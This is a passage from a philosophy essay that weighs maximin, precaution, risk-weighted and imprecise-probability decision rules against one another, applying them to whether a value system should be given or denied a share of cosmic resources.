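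| | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Death | Excellent job, alive |

Maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much the reader wants to go to Chicago. Harsanyi thought this highly irrational. He added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

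He argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement. As the chance of a disaster shrinks towards zero, the disaster should at some point stop determining the choice. Suppose the New York job is worth 40, the Chicago job 100 and death −10,000. Chicago is the better gamble whenever the chance of a crash is below about 0.6 per cent, or one in 170. Maximin keeps the reader in New York even if the chance is one in a trillion.

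Harsanyi's example of the two jobs assumes, as he admits, that nobody who stays in New York dies of anything else. Without that assumption, the worst outcome of either job is death, so maximin favours neither. Likewise, maximin doesn't favour staying at home over crossing the street, since people also die at home. Maximin is therefore less restrictive than Harsanyi suggests, but it isn't much better if it can't choose between the two jobs.

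Harsanyi recalls that maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until people noticed how often these rules led to unacceptable choices. He belonged to the Bayesian school that replaced them. Bayesians think a rational chooser always has degrees of belief to use as probabilities, however thin the evidence. Whether this extends to beliefs about which values are right is a harder question. Harsanyi argues that refusing to state probabilities doesn't avoid them, because someone who follows maximin has to evaluate each option as if she were sure its worst outcome would happen, and this is harder to defend than an honest guess.

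A Rawlsian can answer that planning for a case is different from predicting it. An engineer who designs a bridge to carry a queue of fully loaded lorries doesn't expect one every day. But the engineer also knows roughly what the extra steel costs and how often such queues form, and would not design for a load that is almost certain never to occur.

### What the conditions already rule out

The more direct reply is that Rawls never recommended maximin for choices like this one, which meets only his condition on losses. It fails the condition on probabilities because crash statistics are about as reliable as any probabilities people use. It fails the condition on gains because the guaranteed minimum is a dull, badly paid job, and the reader would much prefer something better.

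The philosopher Alexander Kaufman, in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice* (2013), reconstructs Rawls's argument to rest on the satisfactory minimum. On this reading, caution is rational because one option secures an acceptable life and the others put it at risk. Harsanyi's New Yorker has no acceptable working life to protect, so the argument does not apply to that case.

Suppose instead that the New York job is pleasant and well paid, and the Chicago job is only slightly better. Refusing to fly now looks less foolish, but plenty of people with satisfactory lives fly somewhere for a weekend, and nobody thinks them reckless. A good minimum is evidently not enough to justify refusing when the chooser knows that the danger is tiny. If the plane were an untested prototype whose safety nobody could vouch for, staying in New York would be sensible. So the condition on probabilities matters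 even when the other two hold, unless the possible gain is close to nothing.

Harsanyi anticipated part of this reply. He conceded Rawls's point that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but held that it does so only when the policy it selects has the highest available expected value, or close to it. When maximin conflicts sharply with maximizing expected value, he thought the latter is always the sensible rule.

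He is largely right about the cases Rawls had in mind, since expected value also favours caution when there is little to gain and a great deal to lose. But if the two rules rarely give different answers, a Rawlsian can say that the chooser loses nothing by dropping the probabilities, just as a Bayesian can say that she loses nothing by dropping maximin. The Rawlsian's argument is more useful to people who have to decide together and can't agree on the odds.

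The dispute matters less for the holders than it seems to, because they have no satisfactory minimum on the original numbers. Rawls, as Kaufman reads him, and Harsanyi would therefore agree that maximin gives the holders no good reason to exclude V.

Some of Harsanyi's best-known examples are objections to the difference principle instead. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off, and Harsanyi finds this unacceptable. The example is about fairness between people who all exist, so it counts against dividing galaxies to favour whichever value system would otherwise do worst, but not against caution about how the future will turn out.

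### The charge of incoherence

Harsanyi argued from examples. The philosopher Martin Peterson, in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), tried to prove that precaution conflicts with other things a rational chooser should accept. His main theorem, as Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets it out, has four assumptions:

- Precaution. If two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, the chooser prefers the act with the lower chance, provided that the difference is large enough.
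- Trade-offs, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition. Some real increase in the chance of a catastrophe can be exactly offset by making a good outcome more likely at the expense of a mediocre one.
- Order. The chooser can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Dominance. If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the chooser does not prefer the other.

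No chooser can satisfy all four. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger result that doesn't need dominance or exact offsetting. It requires only that the extra benefit at least make up for the extra danger. This answers an objection by the philosopher Daniel Steel, who asked how anyone could find the exact offset without precise numbers.

The idea of the proof is easy to see if the holders are deciding how many clusters of galaxies to give V. Suppose each further cluster adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and the good that V might do there makes up for it. Suppose also that precaution applies once the difference reaches three points. (The percentages are only for illustration, since the theorem needs no more than judgements about what is likelier than what.)

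| Clusters given to V | Chance of catastrophe | Judged by trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | |
| 2 | 2% | At least as good as 1 |
| 3 | 3% | At least as good as 2 |
| 4 | 4% | At least as good as 3 |

If each row is at least as good as the one above it, then by transitivity giving V four clusters is at least as good as giving it one. But the two differ by three points, so precaution makes one cluster better than four, and the holders can't accept both conclusions.

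They could instead set a fixed limit, ignoring any chance of catastrophe below, say, 5 per cent and refusing anything above it. This avoids the contradiction, but Stefánsson shows that it creates another problem if they still accept trade-offs below the limit. It seems reasonable that someone who prefers one plan to another in every separate part should prefer it overall, as long as the parts don't affect each other. A regulator with a fixed limit can violate this principle by approving every chemical on a list one at a time and then judging the whole list too dangerous.

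The holders could easily do the same. If ten value systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, each would fall below the 5 per cent limit, but the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be nearly 10 per cent. To avoid this, the holders would have to consider every value system at once, including any that nobody had yet thought of. Stefánsson thinks such a task plainly isn't feasible.

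### Whether the theorems count against precaution

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepts that Peterson's theorem is valid but rejects its assumptions, mainly the Archimedean condition on trade-offs. Calling an outcome catastrophic means that ordinary benefits can't make up for it, so someone who believes in precaution has already rejected that condition. The paper concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis, and that this departure doesn't make precaution incoherent.

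That is logically correct, but it means giving up large benefits. Stefánsson points out that most people happily support research on artificial intelligence, despite warnings that it could end in catastrophe, because it promises fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. Someone who refuses every such trade has to oppose all research that adds to the danger, and most defenders of precaution don't want to be that absolutist.

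Boyer-Kassem also objects to how Peterson states precaution, because the principle compares acts only by their most likely catastrophe. Suppose a repair team can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first kills the team in a single circumstance, which has a 10 per cent chance. The second kills them in any of five circumstances, each with a 4 per cent chance. Under Peterson's principle, the team compares 10 with 4 and picks the second method, although it is twice as likely to kill them. (The figures are invented, but the structure is Boyer-Kassem's.) Stefánsson replies that the five circumstances should count as one, since they have the same results, but concedes that the principle makes sense only when each act has one possible catastrophe. The theorems need only such simple cases. If precaution in general implies Peterson's principle in those cases, any problem with the principle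 there is also a problem for precaution in general.

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to incommensurable values, where neither of two things is better and they aren't equally good either. This matters for the choice about space because followers of different value systems may have no common scale for their losses. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) extends the theorem to such values, and to deep uncertainty, in which the likelihoods of many events can't be compared. Stewart does this by asking only which options are acceptable, without assuming that the chooser can rank them.

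Stewart's version needs only two assumptions. The first is precaution, restated as a ban on the more dangerous act. The second, which is very hard to deny, is that in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the chooser may take the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. The two assumptions unsurprisingly conflict, since precaution forbids every such choice and the second assumption permits one. The theorem does not refute Boyer-Kassem's interpretation, because the real disagreement is still about whether any such trade is acceptable. It does show that appealing to incommensurable values or deep uncertainty won't resolve that disagreement.

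### How much of this applies to Rawls's rule

None of these proofs applies to maximin as Rawls restricted it. They all depend on comparing options that could each end in catastrophe. Under Rawls's conditions, the option maximin selects has a satisfactory worst outcome, so only the rejected options could be catastrophic.

Unrestricted maximin also avoids the contradiction, but for reasons that count less in its favor. It ranks options only by their worst outcome, so its rankings are always transitive, but it violates Peterson's precaution principle. If two options have the same catastrophe as their worst outcome, maximin ranks them equally, even if one is ninety times as likely to cause it. Maximin does satisfy the trade-off condition, but only because it ignores any increase in the chance of a catastrophe that was already possible. It never accepts even a tiny chance of catastrophe when a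 safe option is available. Harsanyi had already made this objection about continuity, using the example of a plane ticket.

Stefánsson notes another gap in the results, which don't apply to complete ignorance, where the chooser can't judge any outcome likelier than another. Rawls's condition on probabilities holds fully only in something like that situation. Stefánsson believes that people are almost never in it, and if that is right, the gap covers very few real decisions.

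The conditions keep the holders from contradicting themselves partly by making maximin inapplicable. Suppose the worst outcomes of giving V one, two, three or four clusters were 70, 40, 0 and −50. If the only options were one cluster and four, the condition on losses would hold, because a future worth −50 is intolerable and far below 70. But with all four options available, one of the rejected options has a worst outcome of 40, which is disappointing but not intolerable, so the condition fails. Space can be divided almost as finely as anyone likes, so there will usually be an option whose worst outcome is only slightly worse than that of the safest option. The holders would then lose Rawls's support for choosing the safest share.

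Gardiner's version of the principle is more vulnerable to this objection, because his realism requirement works like a fixed threshold for credibility. The holders might judge that none of ten value systems poses a credible threat on its own, yet find it quite credible that one of the ten will turn out to be abhorrent. They would then include each system when judging it individually but exclude the ten as a group.

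### Caring more about bad outcomes, but not only about them

Someone can accept all of Harsanyi's complaints and still think that expected value gives too little weight to disaster. Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity-aversion from risk-avoidance, and the two lead to different decisions once the odds are known. Suppose V is either right or abhorrent, and the holders learn for certain that the chance of its being abhorrent is 20 per cent. Holders who were wary only because they did not know the odds should now include V, since expected value favours exclusion only above 24 per cent, but risk-avoidant holders might still exclude it.

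Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives a precise rule for risk-avoidance. If an option has only two possible outcomes, and p is the chance of the better one, its score is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst).

The function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p, the score is the expected value. If r(p) is p², a good outcome that is only fairly likely counts for much less. Buchak's example is a choice between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10 per cent chance, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99 per cent chance, and failure at either is worth 0. Expected value slightly favours music, at 1 to 0.99. With r(p) = p², law scores much higher, at 0.98 to 0.1. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, because people may differ in how they balance avoiding a bad life against trying for a superb one.

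Reasonable people's attitudes to risk can differ only within limits. Buchak speculates that a reasonable person might care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it puts all the weight on the worst outcome.

In Buchak's climate example, unrestricted industry carries a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people. If the warming doesn't happen, unrestricted industry is worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of warming to 1 per cent but is worth 0 if the warming doesn't happen. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected value, −25 compared with −100. With the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit, unrestricted industry scores about −764 and limiting emissions about −248, so limiting emissions is clearly favoured.

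Buchak argues that people who choose for others should take the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know that the others feel differently. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs everyone's permission to drive anyway, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late. Her view would commit the holders to a good deal of caution, since they are choosing for vast numbers of future beings.

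It would not commit them to maximin. If V is either right or abhorrent, the rules recommend excluding V when the chance that it is abhorrent exceeds the following levels.

| Rule | Exclude V if the chance that it is abhorrent is above |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 24% |
| Risk-avoidance with r(p) = p² | 17% |
| Risk-avoidance with r(p) = p^2.5 | 14% |
| Maximin | 0% |

Even people near the limit of reasonable caution would include V if they put the chance at 10 per cent. Their rule also escapes the incoherence results. Buchak notes that it satisfies the conditions in Peterson's theorems as long as any increase in the chance of a good outcome counts for something. Under this rule, a big enough benefit can always make up for a small enough danger, as Harsanyi also wanted.

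But the rule still needs probabilities. For choosers who have only a range, Stewart discusses Γ-maximin, which selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It is equivalent to maximising expected value when there is a single probability, and to maximin under complete uncertainty. If the chance that V is abhorrent is between 5 and 30 per cent, the lowest expected value is 6.5 for including V and about 5.5 for excluding it, so the holders should include it, though the margin is small. If the range extends to 35 per cent, the lowest expected value of including V falls to about −8, and they should exclude it. Stewart suggests first discarding any option that is not best under any probability in the range, then applying the cautious rule to the rest. Others have proposed the reverse order, avoiding catastrophe first and comparing expected values afterwards.

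### Weighting the worst and the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. The chooser gives a weight w to the worst outcome of each option and the remaining 1 − w to the best, then picks the option with the highest total. The rule is maximin when w is 1 and maximax when w is 0.

In the original example, excluding V has a worst outcome of 1 and a best of 90, so it scores

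w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 89w.

Including V has a worst outcome of −200 and a best of 95, so it scores

−200w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 295w.

Inclusion wins only if 206w is less than 5, so w must be below about 2.4 per cent. Someone who gave the worst outcome a weight of 3 per cent would still exclude V. On these numbers, very mild pessimism is enough to favour exclusion, which counts against blaming the case for exclusion on maximin's extreme pessimism.

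This is partly because the rule, like Elster's comparison of best outcomes, leaves out most of the value that exclusion could lose if V is right. Minimax regret includes that value. It selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in the same circumstance is smallest. But it also favours exclusion here, because exclusion's largest shortfall is 94 points, compared with 290 for inclusion.

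Unlike maximin, the weighted rule depends on the sizes of the numbers, so it gives quite different answers in the other versions of the example.

| Version of the example | Worst and best if V is excluded | Worst and best if V is included | Inclusion scores higher if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 90 | −200 and 95 | below 2.4% |
| V at its worst leaves the universe empty | 1 and 90 | 0 and 95 | below 83% |
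| Only V would notice the holders' suffering digital minds | −300 and 90 | −200 and 95 | anything from 0 to 100% |
| V is included under a reliable ban on cruelty | 1 and 90 | 70 and 88 | above 2.8% |

In the second version, maximin still recommends exclusion, but the weighted rule recommends it only to someone extremely pessimistic. In the last version, more pessimism makes inclusion more attractive, because the ban protects V's galaxies from the worst outcomes and gives the holders a much better minimum than they could have alone.

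The difficulty is choosing w. It is not a probability, so no evidence about V could show that it should be 10 per cent rather than 50. It also need not be constant. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that Hurwicz was interested in all rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes, including ones whose weights change with the gap between the two. Holders who gave the worst outcome more weight the worse it was would act much like followers of maximin when facing an abhorrent V, and much like ordinary gamblers when the worst outcome was only a disappointment.

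## Whether probabilities about values can be used

Rawls's condition on probabilities is met if the holders cannot defend any estimate that would settle whether to include V. The table's columns combine three things the holders would have to estimate: whether V is right about what is good, what V's followers would do with distant galaxies, and whether those followers would keep an agreement about how to use the galaxies.

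A future worth 95 requires V to be right and its followers to act on their doctrine. If V has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and its followers would then have a 50 per cent chance of acting on it, the chance of that future is 20 per cent. Likewise, a disaster requires that the followers would do something terrible and that no agreement stops them.

Uncertainty about probabilities also comes in degrees. Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, follows the philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve in distinguishing three levels. Uncertainty is moderate when the chooser can give a reasonable range of probabilities, severe when the range is extreme, and maximal when there are no probabilities. A probability can also be exact but hard to work out, like the answer to a long multiplication.

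### How exact the estimates must be

Let r be the chance that V is right and its followers act on their doctrine, and let a be the chance that V is abhorrent. Otherwise V is harmless. In the original example, including V gains 94 points if it is right, loses 2 if it is harmless and loses 290 if it is abhorrent. On average, inclusion is better than exclusion by

94r − 2(1 − r − a) − 290a = 96r − 2 − 288a.

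This is positive when r, the probability that V is right, is more than about two percentage points above three times a, the probability that V is abhorrent.

| Chance that V is right | Inclusion has the higher expected value if the chance that V is abhorrent is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 16% |

Suppose the chance that V is right is 20 per cent. Including V is better by 2.8 points if the chance that it is abhorrent is 5 per cent, but worse by about 3 points if that chance is 7 per cent. Nobody could justify choosing one of these figures over the other. A mistake this close to the threshold would do little harm on average, but the holders' estimate could easily be off by more. If the chance that V is abhorrent were really 15 per cent, including it would leave them 26 points worse off.

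When uncertainty is bounded, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs 100 million dollars and would bring benefits of between 150 million and 5 billion. Regulators should adopt the rule even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie, because the smallest possible benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range includes the break-even point. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from nothing to 900 billion dollars, regulators can't tell from the ranges which is larger.

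If V has a 20 per cent chance of being right, the holders could include it if the evidence put its chance of being abhorrent between 1 and 4 per cent, and exclude it if the range was 8 to 30 per cent. They could not decide from a range of 3 to 9 per cent. In practice, they would also have only a range for V's chance of being right. If that range was 10 to 30 per cent and the chance of V being abhorrent was between 1 and 5 per cent, inclusion could be anywhere from 24 points better than exclusion to 7 points worse.

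Sometimes a chooser doesn't need even a range of probabilities. Jabarian describes a game in which a player draws a ball from an urn, puts it back, draws again and wins if the colours match. One urn has 50 black balls and 50 white, and the other has 100 balls in unknown proportions. If a fraction p of the balls is black, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below a half. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good a choice whatever it contains. V is different, because the best choice depends on the probabilities.

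The holders also need to agree on the size of the possible harm. MacAskill personally estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. If the −200 doesn't already include that weight, it becomes −800 to −2,000. With V's chance of being right still at 20 per cent, the break-even chance that it is abhorrent falls from 6 per cent to 1.9 per cent at −800 and 0.8 per cent at −2,000.

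If a chooser with no information treats every possibility as equally likely, the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. With three columns, equal probabilities favour exclusion by 66 points. If the holders instead listed four versions of V that were right, one that was harmless and one that was abhorrent, equal probabilities would favour inclusion by 14. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal likelihood essentially arbitrary.

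### What V's followers would do

V's record on Earth is a poor guide to what its followers would do over the next million years. Sunstein quotes Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though Elster doubts that anyone would consider acting on it. Harsanyi would reply that people's choices always imply probabilities. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but this would not show that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

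Billionaires' giving is some evidence of how people behave when they become extremely rich. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. V's followers might similarly preach universal benevolence but keep most of their galaxies as collector's items or fill them with shrines to themselves. This is a reason to lower the chance that V would deliver the future worth 95, but we can infer little from it about the chance of cruelty, because using galaxies in these ways would not harm anyone.

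The uncertainty about V's conduct is therefore severe. The holders could perhaps defend putting the probability of disaster between 0.1 and 50 per cent, but that range includes every threshold in the table.

### Whether agreements would hold

Agreements may be easier to assess, because the holders can test whatever enforces them. Under the ban on cruelty in the earlier example, the future scores 85 if V is right, 88 if it is harmless and 70 if it is abhorrent. Suppose V has a 20 per cent chance of being right and a 20 per cent chance of being abhorrent, and that the future would score −200 if an abhorrent V broke the ban. Including V under the ban has the higher expected value as long as an abhorrent V would have less than about a 21 per cent chance of breaking it. Engineers might be able to justify putting the chance below that threshold without knowing the exact figure.

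Anyone who ran 300 independent trials of an AI guard and saw no failures could be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below 1 per cent in those conditions. But conditions in a distant galaxy might be quite different, and if every guard had the same hidden flaw, the trials would not be independent. There is also political doubt, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do not find it obvious that a legal system able to prevent destructive threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

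V could cause a disaster only if the ban failed, so good evidence that the ban would hold is reason to think the danger is limited, even if nobody can predict what V wants. It is weaker evidence that including V is worthwhile. Even with a perfect ban, if V had a 20 per cent chance of being abhorrent, it would need more than about a 6.5 per cent chance of being right to be worth including.

### Credences in moral views

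The holders would therefore have to give V's moral views a credence, or degree of confidence. In *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, Sepielli (2018) uses "uncertaintism" for the view that people should treat moral uncertainty roughly as they treat factual uncertainty.

The main attraction of using credences about values is that some moral views have much better arguments behind them than others. A chooser who refused to use credences would have to take a newly invented doctrine as seriously as one that had survived centuries of criticism. Maximin doesn't avoid this problem. Gardiner limits it to realistic outcomes, and Sunstein observes that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can already assign it some kind of probability. Anyone who wants to apply maximin to moral possibilities therefore needs at least rough credences to decide which possibilities to include.

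Sepielli addresses the worry that moral claims cannot have intermediate probabilities. Nobody can observe how often a moral theory turns out to be true. The same is true of a mathematical conjecture, yet mathematicians have reasonable degrees of confidence in conjectures before anyone proves them. But mathematicians can check their past guesses against later proofs, and moral philosophers have no comparable way to find out how good their guesses are.

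Another worry is how to compare values across theories. V's followers might care about the number of happy minds, while the holders care about leaving nature alone. The example puts both on a single scale from 0 to 100, but nothing in either theory determines how many happy minds are worth one untouched galaxy. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) discusses a related problem with applying expected value to moral uncertainty. A very unlikely view could dominate every decision if its stakes were high enough. A view with a credence of 0.1 per cent and stakes a million times larger would count a thousand times as much as an almost certain rival. The scale in the example prevents this by setting the best attainable future at 100 whichever view is right, but choosing that scale is a moral judgement.

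Some philosophers think these credences should not guide action at all. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, considers someone who believes an act is required, though not very important, but suspects it might be deeply wrong. Harman argues against the intuitive view that this person should play safe and not do it. If Harman is right, the holders' doubts about V's morality would not by themselves give them a reason to hedge. The argument would also count against maximin, since following it means letting a moral view that the chooser probably rejects determine what she does.

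### Cluelessness

Even holders who accept moral credences in principle might not have any that are precise enough to use. Mogensen (2019) discusses a similar problem with charity in *Maximal cluelessness*. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about 4,500 dollars on a 2018 estimate, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about 7,500 dollars to grant a critically ill child's wish. Judged by direct effects alone, the malaria charity is the obvious choice. But saving children could also increase the population, or reduce it if parents then decided to have fewer. A larger population could produce more inventions or do more environmental damage, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. With so many future lives at stake, even a tiny change in that risk could matter more than saving the child.

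Mogensen builds on the work of the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who observed in 2016 that when evidence is this incomplete, it may be right to hold equally imprecise beliefs. The chooser then has a set of probability functions instead of one. Under the maximality rule, she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first option a higher expected value. Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor who follows this rule need not prefer the malaria charity.

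Suppose the holders think V has a 20 per cent chance of being right and a 3 to 9 per cent chance of being abhorrent. Inclusion is about 9 points ahead if the chance of abhorrence is 3 per cent and about 9 points behind if it is 9 per cent, so the maximality rule permits either choice. Imprecise probabilities therefore do not automatically lead to maximin, or even to Γ-maximin. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit the pessimism of Γ-maximin but surely doesn't require it.

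The maximality rule also has a fault, since it can let a chooser turn down a certain gain. Mogensen illustrates this with two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays 15 dollars if a claim is false and loses 10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars, but if the claim's probability could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, the rule allows the chooser to refuse each bet in turn. Holders who judged two rival value systems one at a time could turn down a certain benefit in the same way. Elga concluded that no plausible rule exists for choosers with imprecise credences. Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* follows the philosopher Sarah Moss in replying that such choosers should identify with one precise credence when they have to act.

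Ranges may also be no easier to defend than single numbers. Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that they are just as arbitrary. If the holders can't defend 6 per cent, they probably can't defend exact limits of 3 and 9 per cent either.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni has developed a more radical version of the argument, based on possibilities that people have not conceived of or can describe only vaguely. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) explains that this problem goes beyond uncertainty about known futures. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people must have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank that act higher. Second,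 they have no such reason if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse.

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall doesn't justify assuming that they exactly cancel out. Discovering a new consequence should also change what people believe about the rest.

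If the argument works, it undermines maximin as well as expected value, because the holders can't identify the worst outcome of excluding V if nobody has thought of it yet. They would need another basis for the decision, such as honesty or compassion. DiGiovanni thinks these can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences.

The dispute is ongoing. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered up to 50,000 dollars for an original solution or a decisive critique. Richard Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, replies that DiGiovanni confuses a question with the method for answering it, since the evidence may support an exact credence even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. Chappell also proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run, and thinks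 it is reasonable to expect a nuclear war to make the world worse.

A commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an "Anti-Richard" who judged that starting a nuclear war would be good overall. Chappell answered that no procedure could settle this, just as none could settle whether to trust induction, and that people have to judge the claims for themselves.

That is a reasonable defence of having beliefs about difficult questions, but it doesn't help the holders much, because they have to justify their decision to others. If they told V's followers that V had a 4 per cent chance of being right, and could defend that figure only as their best judgement, the followers could offer 60 per cent on the same grounds.

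### Where a published estimate comes from

Some researchers do assign numbers to such questions. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent after encountering some of the arguments in the essay he wrote with Moorhouse for Forethought, and settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying them further.

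The estimate is a summary of philosophical arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the best futures are a narrow target and that most people are unlikely to converge on the right values. But they think a minority with the right values could achieve a lot through trade, unless threats or concentrated power prevented it. They have no sample of past civilisations to check any of this against, and MacAskill's number rose at least fivefold because of arguments alone. The estimate is also for the future as a whole, so the holders can't infer from it how likely any particular value system is to be right.

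The number is still useful for MacAskill's purpose of comparing the benefit of making survival certain with the benefit of making the surviving future as good as possible. With an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best one, the second benefit is 36 times as large as the first, since 0.8 × 0.9 is 36 times 0.2 × 0.1. If the figures are 95 and 5 per cent, it is 361 times as large. The second benefit remains larger across a wide range of guesses, whereas a difference of two percentage points can reverse the decision about V.

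### Whether reflection would supply the missing probabilities

Superintelligent AI might improve these estimates. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. If the holders ran such simulations of V's followers and 3 per cent ended in cruelty, they would have something like a frequency for V's future conduct. That frequency would be useful only if the simulations were accurate and the followers acted on the results of their reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would act on them. They compare this to someone who suspects that endless ethical reflection would lead her to spend her money on strangers, but still buys her partner a birthday present.

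Frequencies of this kind would not show which moral view is right. But if people with very different starting points all reached the same view, that view would deserve more confidence. AI could clear up factual disagreements and errors of reasoning, which probably cause many moral disputes today.

Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless think that widespread convergence on the right view is unlikely. In World Values Survey data, societies tend to become more secular and put more emphasis on self-expression as they grow richer. People with modern values will naturally see this as moral progress towards a common view, but it could be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars, or an effect of economic conditions that AI will end. Some moral views even count recent history as a decline. For example, a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible could regret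 that American families became smaller, since the United States might otherwise have more than a billion people.

Their more general argument depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may seem so alien that people avoid learning it, or learn it and do nothing. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brains produce them most efficiently.

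On the objective reading, people could believe the truth without acting on it, so convergence of belief could still be evidence. It would be stronger evidence if AI systems and aliens converged too, since humans might agree only because they share a history and biology.

If "V is right" just means that the holders would endorse V after careful reflection, then giving it a probability is partly a matter of predicting what they would endorse, and simulations could test that prediction. But the result might depend on the method of reflection. If one method led to V in 30 per cent of runs and another in 2 per cent, the holders would have to decide how much weight to give each method. More computing power could make both percentages more precise, but it would not settle the weights.

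### How far the condition holds

Rawls's condition on probabilities is least well met for agreements. Holders who tested an enforcement system thoroughly could probably defend a range for its failure rate, and the choice may depend only on whether that rate is below about one in five. For V's conduct, the condition largely holds today, though accurate simulations could change that. For whether V is right, it holds at least partly, because the holders can rule out some absurd doctrines but cannot justify a credence precise enough for a close decision. It would hold fully only if moral views could not have probabilities, which philosophers have not established.

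This satisfies the condition for V as the example describes it, because V's chances of being right and of being abhorrent both matter and neither has a narrow range. But the condition would not hold for every value system. If a group's doctrine demanded eternal torture for unbelievers, the holders could reasonably judge that the doctrine was more likely to be abhorrent than right. At the example's stakes, that comparison alone would give exclusion the higher expected value, so the holders would not need maximin to justify excluding the group.

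## Whether gains above the minimum matter

Rawls's second condition for maximin requires the holders of a value system to care very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, even if they cannot defend any probabilities. Whether they meet it depends largely on how they think value grows with resources. On some views the billionth galaxy matters as much as the first, while on others a civilisation has nearly everything worth having before it leaves its own galaxy.

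### Linear and satiable views

Let r be a share of all reachable resources, from 0 to 1. Let v(r) be the greatest value anyone could achieve with that share, as a fraction of what they could achieve with everything.

On a linear view, v(r) = r. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, since each new galaxy could hold as many happy people as the last. On a satiable view, v(r) is close to 1 even when r is small. One such view has the formula

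v(r) = 1 − exp(−1000r),

where exp(−1000r) falls rapidly towards zero as r grows.

| Share of resources | Value on the linear view | Value on the satiable view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 10% | almost exactly 100% |

Suppose the guaranteed minimum is a 1 per cent share. Someone with the satiable view could gain at most another 0.005 per cent of the possible value, so she meets Rawls's condition about as fully as anyone could. Someone with the linear view could gain another 99 per cent, so she fails the condition as originally worded, though she may meet the restated version.

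Total exclusion would still harm the followers of a satiable V, because a share of 1 per cent would bring them nearly everything they want. Satiability suggests that a small share is enough, and it also makes denying that share harder to justify.

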